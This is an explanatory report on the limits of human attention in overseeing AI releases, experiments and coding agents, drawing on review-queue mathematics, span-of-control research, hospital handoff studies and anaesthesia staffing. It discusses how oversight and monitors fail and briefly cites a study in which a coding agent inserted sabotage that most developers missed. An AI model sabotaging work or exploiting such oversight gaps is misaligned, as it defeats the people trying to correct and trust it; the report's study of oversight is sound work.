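# Limits of human attention in overseeing many AI models, releases and experiments at once

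## Why one person cannot follow everything

Human oversight of an AI system means knowing what the system is doing well enough to notice a problem, and having the authority to stop or change it. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, both refer to human oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that a person watching a system as it runs needs to understand it, be able to detect its failures, and have enough time to step in before the harm happens. These conditions are hard to meet even for one person overseeing one system. At a company that builds large AI models, one person may be responsible for many systems that colleagues keep changing.

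A person's span of attention is the number of things they can follow well enough to notice when one goes wrong. Coverage is the share of models, changes or runs that a person or automatic monitor has examined. If the number of things to watch grows faster than the number of people watching them, either coverage falls or each check gets shorter.

### What there is to watch

A company first trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Part of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic rule scores the attempt, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A task and its scoring rule together are called a training environment, and a badly written rule can reward behavior that nobody wanted. The company also tests the model, and each attempt at a test task, called an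 evaluation run, leaves a transcript that someone could read.

A deployment is a model in use, whether by the public, by selected partners or inside the company, and one model can have all three kinds at once. A release is any change to a deployment that can alter how the model behaves, such as new weights, a new default setting or a new system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation.

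Outsiders can count only the largest releases. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists eight flagship models released by Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and six by OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) between January and September 22, 2026. That is 14 in 265 days, or one every 19 days. A widely shared chart in the same article put the two companies' average gap between releases at 73 days in 2023. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models within three days, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a report by the US broadcaster CNBC.

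*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, in data from the web-hosting company Vercel, a model's use has a half-life of six weeks. If a problem takes two months to surface, most of Vercel's customers may already have left the model, and the people responsible for it may be busy with its successor.

The numbers inside the companies are much larger, mainly because AI agents now do a good part of the work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using other software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. That is an average of about 25 hours of agent running time for each day a researcher worked. More researchers were running four or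 more agents at once, which closely resembles an anaesthetist supervising several operations. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.

Agents have also spread beyond research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's use in June 2026 was 56 times its level of the previous November, and the legal department's was 13 times. All of this use is part of internal deployments that somebody has to monitor.

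Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a better guide to how much there is to read. The same document mentions a routine upgrade that began crashing "tens of thousands of training jobs", which gives some idea of how much a single change can affect.

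### Reading, waiting and interactions

Suppose a team makes 40 changes a day, and each takes 15 minutes to read properly. Reading them all takes 10 hours. A reviewer who has 6 hours for the job gets through 24 of them, so coverage is 60%. As a formula, with H for the reviewer's hours, n for the number of changes and t for the hours each one needs:

coverage = H / (n × t), up to a ceiling of 100%

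The team can raise coverage by adding reviewers, making fewer changes, or reading faster. Reading faster is the tempting option because it adds no expense and is hard to notice. At 9 minutes per change, the same reviewer finishes all 40 within the 6 hours, which raises coverage to 100% but gives each change 40% less attention.

An automatic reviewer can check changes that people don't have time to read. At Anthropic, Claude reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. When Anthropic applied the tool to past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code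 as quickly as Claude writes it.

Waiting is a limit of its own. A reviewer can have enough hours for the work and still keep people waiting, because changes do not arrive evenly and some take longer to review than others. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer, arrivals at random moments, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can finish μ reviews a day and λ changes arrive, the mean delay between a change arriving and its review ending is

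mean delay = 1 / (μ − λ) days

For a reviewer who can finish 10 reviews a day, the formula gives these results:

| Changes arriving per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean delay | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

Increasing arrivals from 9 to 9.5 adds about 6% to the work but doubles the delay. At 10, the formula no longer applies because the backlog has no stable average and tends to grow as long as changes keep coming. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* treats supervision in general as a queue, in which workers wait their turn for the supervisor.

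The delay stays down to a fifth of a day only because the reviewer is idle half the time, which looks like a waste of money. If a company fills the reviewer's day, teams will either hold finished changes for days or release them first and have them reviewed afterwards. Alerts queue in the same way, and the system that triggered an alert usually keeps running while the alert waits.

The remaining limit concerns combinations. Two changes can each be harmless alone and cause trouble together, so a careful reviewer has to think about pairs. Each of n changes can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting any pair twice:

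number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Two changes can cause a fault together that neither causes alone, so checking for such faults means considering pairs of changes. Three changes make 3 pairs, and 20 make 190. The team with 40 changes a day has 780 pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take 13 hours, which is more than the 10 hours it takes to read the changes themselves. Even that could miss faults that occur only when three changes coincide.

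Most pairs of changes are unrelated, and an experienced reviewer can dismiss them at a glance, but only by knowing something about both changes. That is why extra staff help less here than they do with reading or waiting. If two people take 20 changes each, each has 190 pairs to consider, and the other 400 pairs combine a change from one person with a change from the other. Any division of review between teams has to cover such pairs.

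### Span of control and the scarcity of attention

In *Relationship in Organization*, a reprint of a 1933 paper, Graicunas (1937) counted pairs of people as well as individuals to explain why managers get into trouble when too many people report to them. Writers on management call the number of direct subordinates the span of control. Graicunas began with what psychologists of the time called the span of attention, a narrower idea than the one defined above. They had found that most people can hold about six digits in mind after hearing them once. He then pointed out that a manager must keep track of relationships as well as individuals. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each man separately and with the two as a pair, and he must also bear in mind what each thinks of the other.

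Graicunas's fullest count gives n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1) relationships for n subordinates, which is 44 for four, 100 for five and 24,708 for twelve. He concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

The growth in relationships is real, but Graicunas gave little support for his cut-off. He assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups of them. Those are exactly the numbers his own formulas give for four subordinates, so he had assumed the cut-off from the start. He offered no measurement of how many relationships a real manager could follow.

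Graicunas noted an exception to his rule that has held up better than the rule itself. He observed that a supervisor's load is far lighter when subordinates' work does not overlap. His example was a British general in the First World War with six direct subordinates, three of whom commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Changes to an AI model are seldom so separate, because a new system prompt, a new default setting and new weights all affect the same answers, whichever team made them.

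The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so most of the burden falls on the reader. Sending a report to 50 more people takes the sender almost no time, but may take each of them ten minutes to read.

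Simon concluded from this that a new computer system or department relieves the rest of an organization only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. A dashboard that gives a manager 200 more charts to read each morning fails this test, however accurate the charts are. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents does well on it. According to IT Brief UK, the company's system examined tens of millions of internal agent runs in five months and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, which went to people for review. That is fewer than one in 10,000, which a small team can read. Neither the counts nor Simon's test shows whether the monitor flagged the right conversations.

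Later research has found no single ideal span. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, published in *Management Science*, presents a mathematical model of a company that weighs its managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions. In the model, the best span is wider at lower levels of the hierarchy than at the top, and it depends on how much weight the company gives to delay. A company concerned only with speed should have the same span at every level.

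Survey data also suggest that no single number is right for everyone. In *Span of Control*, Harter reports that the average US manager in Gallup's polling had 12.1 direct subordinates in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. The median stayed at five or six, and the average is higher because a minority of teams are very large. Gallup found that the right size depends on how engaged the team is, how talented the manager is, how often the manager gives useful feedback, and how much of the manager's time goes on other work. Managers spent a median of 40% of their time on these other tasks. A reviewer who did the same would have 4.8 hours of an eight-hour day left, enough for 19 of the 40 changes in the example above. The survey is only indirect evidence about oversight, because Gallup mostly measured engagement, productivity and staff turnover, and an engaged, productive team can still miss a fault.

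Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2014) studied attention more directly in *Span of Control and Span of Attention*, using detailed records of how chief executives spend their time. Those with larger executive teams spent more of their time inside the company, in planned meetings with several people from different departments. This is a correlation, but it fits Graicunas's point that extra subordinates bring extra coordination. When the researchers discussed the results with executives on a course at Harvard Business School, they also noticed that the executives' own account of their time differed a good deal from the records. If that holds for reviewers too, asking them what they examined is a poor way to measure coverage.

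### Four ways oversight fails

When a fault gets through, it matters where the chain broke, because the remedies have little in common. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, lapses of attention, miscommunication and slow detection among the causes. For tracing an incident, it is more useful to follow the information from the system to the person who could have stopped it. It can stop at four points:

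- Nobody looked. The change, run or alert was outside coverage, or was still waiting in a queue when the harm happened.
- Someone looked and missed it. The reviewer was hurried or lacked the knowledge to recognize the fault, or examined two changes separately when the trouble lay in the combination.
- Someone saw it and did not pass it on. The observer may have thought it minor, assumed that others knew, or had no obvious person to tell.
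- Someone heard about it and did not act. The warning reached a person with the authority to stop or change the system, and that person doubted it, put it off or judged that stopping would cost too much.

Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers examine 60% of faulty changes, recognize the fault in 80% of those, and report 90% of the faults they recognize, and that managers act on 90% of the reports. Multiplying the four shares gives about 39%, so the company stops about 39 of every 100 faulty changes. Of the 61 that get through, reviewers never examine 40, miss the fault in 12, and recognize but don't report the fault in about 5. Managers receive reports on the other 4 or so but don't act on them. If reviewers examined every faulty change, the company would stop about 65, and the rest would still get through because reviewers missed or didn't report the fault, or managers didn't act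 on the report.

More staff or better monitors can help with faults that nobody looked at. They help much less when an engineer noticed a fault but told no one, and the spread of agents may be making that problem worse. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Anthropic quotes an employee who says that small favors between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude creates none. Both companies present the change mainly as time saved, which is probably right, but conversations about broken experiments also let one team hear about another's problems without anyone having to write a report.

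The four failures can be hard to tell apart after an incident. A log that records only the reviewer's name and approval looks the same whether they read the change for 15 minutes or never opened it. To tell the failures apart, investigators need a record of what people opened and for how long, what they noted, whom they told, and what that person decided.

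## Hospital handoffs: the I-PASS studies

A problem can be overlooked because the person who knew about it has gone home. A handoff transfers responsibility, and the knowledge required to carry it out, from one person or team to another. Hospitals hand over patients at every shift change, and medical researchers have measured what goes wrong afterwards.

### Why hospitals hand patients over so often

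Patients need care around the clock and doctors have to sleep, so doctors hand patients over to one another and explain each patient's condition. Most of the research on these handoffs follows residents, the doctors in specialist training who do much of the daily work on the wards of teaching hospitals. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* notes that handoffs became more frequent after US training programs limited residents to 80 hours of work a week. The limit makes residents less exhausted, but the added handoffs are a drawback.

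Evening is probably the worst time for a handoff. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor takes on more patients than a day doctor, has never met most of them, and has fewer senior colleagues to ask. The doctor going off duty may be tired and rushed, and so more likely to leave out something important, according to Harvard Medical School. Residents had long learned fixed formats for taking a patient's history and for presenting a case on the morning round, but few had learned one for handing off patients at the end of a shift.

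Some facts never get passed on, and others arrive wrong or out of date. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, finds that miscommunication contributes to about two thirds of the most serious adverse events. That figure covers every kind of miscommunication, but papers on handoffs sometimes quote it as if it covered only handoffs.

### The five parts of I-PASS

The pediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan developed I-PASS with colleagues in the early 2010s. The letters stand for five things that two doctors cover for each patient, aloud and in writing:

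- **Illness severity.** The outgoing doctor starts with how sick the patient is. Without this, the receiver gets a list of names and no idea whom to see first.
- **Patient summary.** This covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, what the doctors think is going on, and the plan. It preserves the history. A temperature of 38.5°C is good news if it was 40°C at noon, and bad news if it was normal.
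- **Action list.** The outgoing doctor lists what remains to be done, so that a blood test doesn't go unread because each doctor thought the other was waiting for it.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans.** The outgoing doctor says what might go wrong overnight and what to do if it does. A doctor who has spent all day with a patient has usually thought about this already, and the receiver would otherwise have to work it out alone at three in the morning.
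- **Synthesis by the receiver.** The incoming doctor repeats the main points and the plan back, and asks questions. This catches misunderstandings while the person who can correct them is still in the room.

In the last part, the receiver repeats the plan back. This is the only part that tests what the receiver has understood, which a signature or a click on "acknowledged" cannot do. A better summary or action list improves what the outgoing doctor says, but the receiver may still mishear it or nod along while thinking about another patient.

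### Nine hospitals, before and after

Starmer and colleagues reported the main test of I-PASS in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). They worked with nine pediatric training programs in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard handoff at the start. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again for six more. The two counts covered the same months of the year, so winter illnesses and new residents should not have distorted the comparison.

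The mnemonic was only one part of the program. Residents took a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback, and each hospital added the I-PASS headings to its written handoff form. There were also posters and a logo.

Counting errors also took a lot of work. A research nurse at each hospital reviewed the ward's records and orders five days a week, read formal incident reports, asked ward nurses about problems, and collected a survey from residents after their shifts. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed on about 70% of incidents, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and settled the rest by discussion.

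The researchers counted as a medical error any preventable failure in care, whether or not it hurt anyone. A preventable adverse event is harm that results from an error, and a non-preventable one is harm from treatment that the staff carried out correctly. The counts covered 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | down 23% |
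| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | down 30% |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | not significant |

That is about six fewer errors per 100 admissions, and one fewer harmful event for every 70 or so.

Handoffs took about as long as before, averaging 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 minutes after it, a difference well within chance. A typical session of about 11 patients still took a little under half an hour. Observers who timed residents also found no significant change in how long residents spent with patients or at the computer. For anyone short of reviewers, this is the most attractive result in the study, because the hospitals got better handoffs in about the same time, though they did have to pay for the training.

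The flat rate of non-preventable harm is a useful check because the nurses who collected the incidents knew which period they were in. If they had simply become less watchful, that rate would probably have fallen too. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other improvements at the studied hospitals over the same year, such as better record software, could account for part of the fall.

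The results also varied between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At one of the other three they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be due to chance. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine, so a better handoff did not guarantee fewer errors.

Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, while medication errors, by far the most common kind, barely changed (12.0 to 11.1). A plausible explanation is that handoffs matter most for information nobody has written down, since a doctor can look up a dose in the patient's record, but the reasoning behind a diagnosis is often known only to a colleague.

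### Thirty-two hospitals, reporting on themselves

Between 2015 and 2017, Starmer, Spector and colleagues took the program to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and included wards for adults (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Outside coaches helped each hospital, but with much less money and staff than in the earlier trial.

Senior doctors who watched the handoffs found that, at the start, only 20% of spoken handoffs and 10% of written ones usually or always contained all five parts. By the end, the figures were 66% and 74%. The share of handoffs in which the receiver gave a very good or excellent synthesis rose from 31% to 83%.

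Residents also reported about 47% fewer harmful events caused by poor handoffs. Major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3.

The 47% fall is weaker evidence than the 30% fall because it relies on residents' reports, with no nurse reviewing the records. Residents filled in a survey at the end of each ward rotation, recalling how many patients had come to harm and judging whether a handoff was to blame. About 59% replied. They all knew whether their hospital had introduced I-PASS, which could have biased their answers in either direction. Residents who had just finished the training may have expected fewer bad handoffs, or may have become better at spotting them.

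The starting rate of 1.7 major events per resident per year also rests on few cases. The 245 surveys from before the change each covered roughly two to four weeks of work, which adds up to between 9 and 19 years of residents' time. At that rate, there were about 16 to 32 major events across all the hospitals.

Like the nine-hospital study, this one is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The organizers chose the hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for the support their managers promised. Several of the researchers, including Starmer and Landrigan, own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. They designed the study before the company existed and had separate statisticians analyze the data, so the shares are a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the result.

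Neither study can show which part of the program helped, because the hospitals introduced the mnemonic, the training, the observation and the new forms together. The case for having the receiver repeat the plan is strong in principle, but the researchers did not test it separately.

Other hospitals have found it easier to improve handoffs than to show that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better 18 months later. Readmissions and complications such as blood clots did not change significantly. Such outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes the difficulty of keeping the habit going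 as the program's most evident limitation.

### Changing the anaesthetist during an operation

The I-PASS studies compare good handoffs with poor ones, while research on anaesthesia examines whether patients do worse when a handoff happens at all. In a long operation, one anaesthetist sometimes hands over to another and does not return.

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, reviewed 14 studies of anesthesia handoffs during surgery. The largest, by Jones and colleagues (2018), covered 313,066 major operations in the Canadian province of Ontario, of which 1.9% involved a complete handoff. Among those patients, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, against 29% of the rest. Operations with a handoff also tended to be longer and more urgent, and the patients somewhat sicker. After Jones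 and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank to 36% against 29%, which would still mean one extra bad outcome for every 15 handoffs.

A randomized trial found no such harm. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality, readmission, or postoperative*, assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centers to either a complete handoff or none. The same kinds of bad outcome occurred in 30% of patients with a handoff and 33% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.8 percentage points in favor of the handoff to 1.9 points against it. The Ontario estimate of about 7 points against handoffs is far outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

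One likely reason is that handoffs and bad outcomes have a common cause. An operation that runs into trouble takes longer, and a longer operation is more likely to run past the end of somebody's shift. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, by O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, covers 12,111 operations at two American hospitals. The odds of a complication were 58% higher when the senior anaesthetist changed during the operation, and still 51% higher after adjusting for the patient's age, sex and general health. When the researchers also adjusted for the operation's length and complexity and for whether it began in the evening or at a weekend, the difference fell to 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

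Jones and colleagues had also adjusted for length and urgency, so this cannot be the whole explanation. But their billing records did not give the time of the handoff, and there is no billing code for an operation that is going badly. Randomization deals with this problem because random assignment does not depend on how the operation is going.

The conditions differed as well. Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of a talk by Meersch notes that the German trial left out operations at night and at weekends, when tired staff might lose more information in a handoff. The trial also involved a senior anaesthetist responsible for three or four operating rooms, who may have known the patient before and after the handoff, whereas an anaesthetist in Ontario usually works alone. None of the German hospitals used a standard handoff protocol, although the researchers told staff what information to pass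 on. A handoff can also help, because a rested replacement may notice something a tired colleague has missed.

Zou and colleagues pooled eight of the studies and put the increase in death and serious illness at 44%. That figure deserves little weight. In the review's own table, six of the eight studies have adjusted estimates between 11% lower and 9% higher odds, so it is hard to see how the pooled increase could be 44%. The reviewers also warn that the results vary enormously between studies and do not establish a cause. The trial is the better guide for planned daytime surgery, and the effect of handoffs at night is still an open question.

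This doesn't contradict the I-PASS results. Handoffs are probably most dangerous when the receiver can't see the situation for themselves. An incoming anaesthetist has one patient in plain view, with pulse and blood pressure on a screen and the surgeon across the table. A resident taking over a ward at night has a dozen or so patients in different rooms and relies much more on what the last doctor said.

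### An I-PASS note for an AI evaluation

An engineer who takes over a running test of an AI model is usually closer to the resident's position. In this invented example, a company is testing a new model on 2,000 programming tasks, with three attempts at each, which makes 6,000 evaluation runs. Lena has looked after the test all day, and Omar takes over at 18:00. She writes:

| Part | Lena's note |
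|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs watching. The test is still running, but something has been off since 15:00. |
| Patient summary | This is the third version of the new model. The release team needs the result at 10:00 tomorrow. The disk filled up at 15:00 and I restarted the test. Of the 3,000 runs before that, 1% ended without an answer. Of the 900 since, 6% have. I suspect slow test machines but haven't confirmed it. |
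| Action list | Omar: read 20 of the failed transcripts by 20:00, and check disk space at 22:00. Lena: send the result to the release team at 09:30. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If more than 10% of runs since the restart fail, pause the test and call me. If the model reaches any system outside the test, stop everything, keep the logs and call the security engineer on duty. You can do either without asking anyone. |
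| Synthesis by the receiver | Omar repeats the plan to me before I leave. |

Omar says he will read 20 transcripts by eight, check the disk at ten, and pause the test if failures go above 10%. He adds that they are well below that, since the dashboard shows only 2%. Lena realizes that 2% is the failure rate for the whole test, including the 3,000 runs from before the restart.

If 15% of the runs after the restart had failed, well above Lena's limit, the test would have ended with 450 failures from those runs and 30 from before, or 8% of all 6,000 runs. Omar would have watched the dashboard all night without ever seeing 10%. Lena's note was complete and correct, and he had read it. They found the misunderstanding only because he had to say the plan aloud.

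The summary gives Omar enough information to recognize a problem, and the contingency plan gives him the authority to stop the test. He needs both to oversee the test, because without the plan he might well see the failures climb and wait for Lena to wake up.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

A ward patient has one chart, one bed and a doctor named on the record. Information about an AI experiment may be spread over a settings file, a folder of transcripts, a dashboard and a chat thread, and several teams may be testing the same model without knowing about one another. Lena can therefore hand over only the part she has seen.

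Doctors also share a sense of what is normal. Any night doctor knows that a temperature of 40°C is high, but an engineer who sees 6% of runs fail in a new test may have nothing to compare that rate with. This makes the equivalent of the patient summary more important in an engineer's handoff than in a hospital, and harder to write.

At 2.5 minutes each, handing over 40 experiments would take 100 minutes, and hardly anyone would do it. A team could instead sort them by severity, talk through the five that need watching in under 15 minutes, and leave a written line on each of the rest. I-PASS, however, calls for a spoken and a written handoff for every patient, and the hospital trials provide no evidence about how much this shortcut would miss.

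Unlike doctors with a patient, engineers can often pause a test until the person who understands it comes back. If nobody urgently needs the test, it may be safest to wait for that person instead of handing it off. A model that customers are using is much harder to pause.

I-PASS also covers only colleagues who take over from one another. With a surgical checklist, a team confirms set points before going ahead. Neither provides a route for passing a warning up to someone more senior, and at OpenAI in summer 2026, warnings failed to reach the responsible leaders.

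The biggest difference is that an experiment may have no owner. The engineer who started it may have moved to another team, or an AI agent may have launched it as one step in a longer task. The experiment keeps using computers and producing transcripts that nobody has agreed to read. I-PASS depends on having someone to give the handoff and someone to receive it. If an experiment has no owner, the company first has to find it and put someone in charge, and that person has to reconstruct the equivalent of the patient summary from the logs.

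## One supervisor for several operations: anaesthesia and coding agents

One person may own a dozen experiments at once. American hospitals have a similar problem. An anaesthesiologist, a doctor who specializes in anaesthesia, is often responsible for several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or another trained colleague stays with each patient throughout. According to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, this is the most common way of staffing anaesthesia in the United States. Like an engineer with several coding agents, the doctor moves between jobs while others do the minute-by-minute work.

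### Covering up to four operations

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) examined whether patients fare worse when their anaesthesiologist has more operations to cover. Burns and colleagues used electronic records of major operations, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. They used doctors' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering during that patient's surgery. For example, if the doctor covered two operations during the first hour of a two-hour surgery and four during the second, that patient's figure was three.

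The researchers then matched patients so that the groups were similar in recorded health, type of operation and hospital, which left 578,815 people. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication, such as bleeding, infection or heart trouble.

| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients | Death or major complication (adjusted) |
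|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Another 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist with no other operation to cover. The main comparisons use the 1-to-2 group as the baseline, so they don't show whether taking on a second operation causes harm.

The odds of a bad outcome were 4% higher in the middle group than in the baseline group (95% confidence interval 1% to 8%), and 15% higher in the busiest group (9% to 21%). The busiest group had about one extra death or major complication for every 145 patients. The effect is small for such a large increase in workload, probably because every patient still had a trained person in the room. Most of the rise came beyond three operations. This is roughly the pattern to expect if delays grow faster than workload, as they do in a reviewer's queue.

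Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the records. An anaesthesiologist may cover four rooms because two colleagues are ill, and the surgeons and nurses may be short-handed that day too, which would make wide coverage look more dangerous than it is. The bias could also run the other way. Sachin Kheterpal, a professor of anaesthesiology at Michigan, says covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals followed that rule, patients in the busiest group had better prospects to begin with, and the true effect is larger than the table suggests.

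A randomized trial of anaesthesia handoffs found none of the harm that the largest observational study had reported, which is a reason for caution about this result too. The difference in this study is much smaller than the one in the observational study of handoffs, so a modest hidden difference between the groups could account for it. The study also covers only part of anaesthesia practice. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* notes that the researchers excluded operations in which the anaesthesiologist gave the anaesthetic in person and those in which residents did much of the work. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 15% figure is not reliable enough to use for planning.

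### The fan-out estimate

Burns and colleagues measured outcomes at ratios that hospitals had already chosen. Robotics researchers have tried to estimate in advance how many machines one person can run. Writing in 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out and derived it from two quantities. The neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user last attended to it. The interaction time is how long it takes to attend to it. The share of the user's time that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

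fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a coding agent works for 20 minutes without help and then needs a 5-minute check, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents. The supervisor checks each in turn, and when the fifth check ends, the first agent has been working for 20 minutes and is due for another check.

This schedule leaves the supervisor no free time, and the calculation ignores the time it takes to switch between agents. If the supervisor needs 5 minutes to recall what an agent was doing and why, each check takes 10 minutes and the fan-out drops to three. Even 2.5 minutes of switching would bring it below four.

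Agents also ask for help when they need it, which may be when the supervisor is busy with another one. Suppose that the working times and checks vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes, and that an agent stops while it waits. The standard queueing model for one repairer looking after a fixed number of machines then gives these results, before any switching time:

| Agents | Share of the time that two or more need the supervisor | Mean wait before a check | Mean number of agents working |
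|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 2.3 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 38% | 4.0 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 55% | 6.2 minutes | 3.2 |

With perfect timing, four of the five agents would be working at any moment, but with random timing only about three are. More than half the time, at least two agents need the supervisor simultaneously. If the agents keep working while they wait, the company loses no work, but each agent runs an average of six minutes past the point where someone should have checked it.

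Olsen and Goodrich recognized that their formula is optimistic, because someone running several robots has to remember what each one is doing, so interaction time rises as robots are added. They also gave the example of a robot that is moving quickly toward its target but into a dead end. It is doing well by the usual measure of progress, so a supervisor who relies on that measure will leave it alone. For oversight, neglect time should be how long an agent can run before it might do damage, which could be much shorter than how long it stays productive.

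The interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later calculated it from the number of robots people kept active. By the same method, a developer who can keep only three of these 20-minute agents going is spending about 10 minutes on each check, even if the typing takes only one minute.

A 5-minute check also can't cover much of what an agent has written. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). An average adult reads about 5.3. In 5 minutes a person can read about 1,600 tokens, which is 3% or 4% of the 41,000 to 56,000 that an agent produces if it writes for 20 minutes without a break. Agents pause, for example to run tests, so the real share is higher, but someone supervising five agents is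 still reading only samples of their work. A supervisor who read everything could hardly run more than one agent.

### What developers manage in practice

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents at once. Most worked with two to four at a time, and three was the most common number. All found this demanding. By the time one developer got back to the first agent, they could not remember what they had told it. The signals the developers missed most often were errors and requests for clarification, which also needed the quickest response. Some found out only by chance that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

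The researchers then ran an experiment with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small projects, with six tasks and 20 minutes for each project. On one project they used an ordinary coding assistant, and on the other they also had a planning tool and a dashboard that flagged agents needing attention. With the added tools, they ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest, up from 2.3, and finished an average of 5.7 tasks, up from 4.2. They also thought they could comfortably supervise four agents in future, compared with 2.6 without them.

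Participants' sense of control did not improve significantly, nor did their sense of whether their interventions had worked. Long and colleagues concluded that making agents easier to monitor does not by itself make their work easier to verify. Participants also didn't have to review or merge code, which is the part of the job that matters most for oversight. They chose how many agents to run, so the results can't show how quality changes between two agents and four. An equivalent of the anaesthesia research would plant faults and count how many of them people caught at each number of agents.

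Some evidence suggests that even one agent is hard to check. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that the agent had put into the code. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the sabotage. A good alert is of little use if the person receiving it has stopped taking alerts seriously. In a case covered later, reviewers at an AI company dismissed training environments that had been flagged.

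### Alarm fatigue and approval fatigue

Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. A bedside monitor sounds whenever a reading crosses a set limit, often because the patient has moved or a sensor has slipped. The Joint Commission reported in a 2013 alert that an estimated 85% to 99% of hospital alarm signals need no action from staff. A nurse who ignores one is therefore usually right, which makes the habit hard to break. Staff respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarm off, and the rare alarm that matters sounds much like the others.

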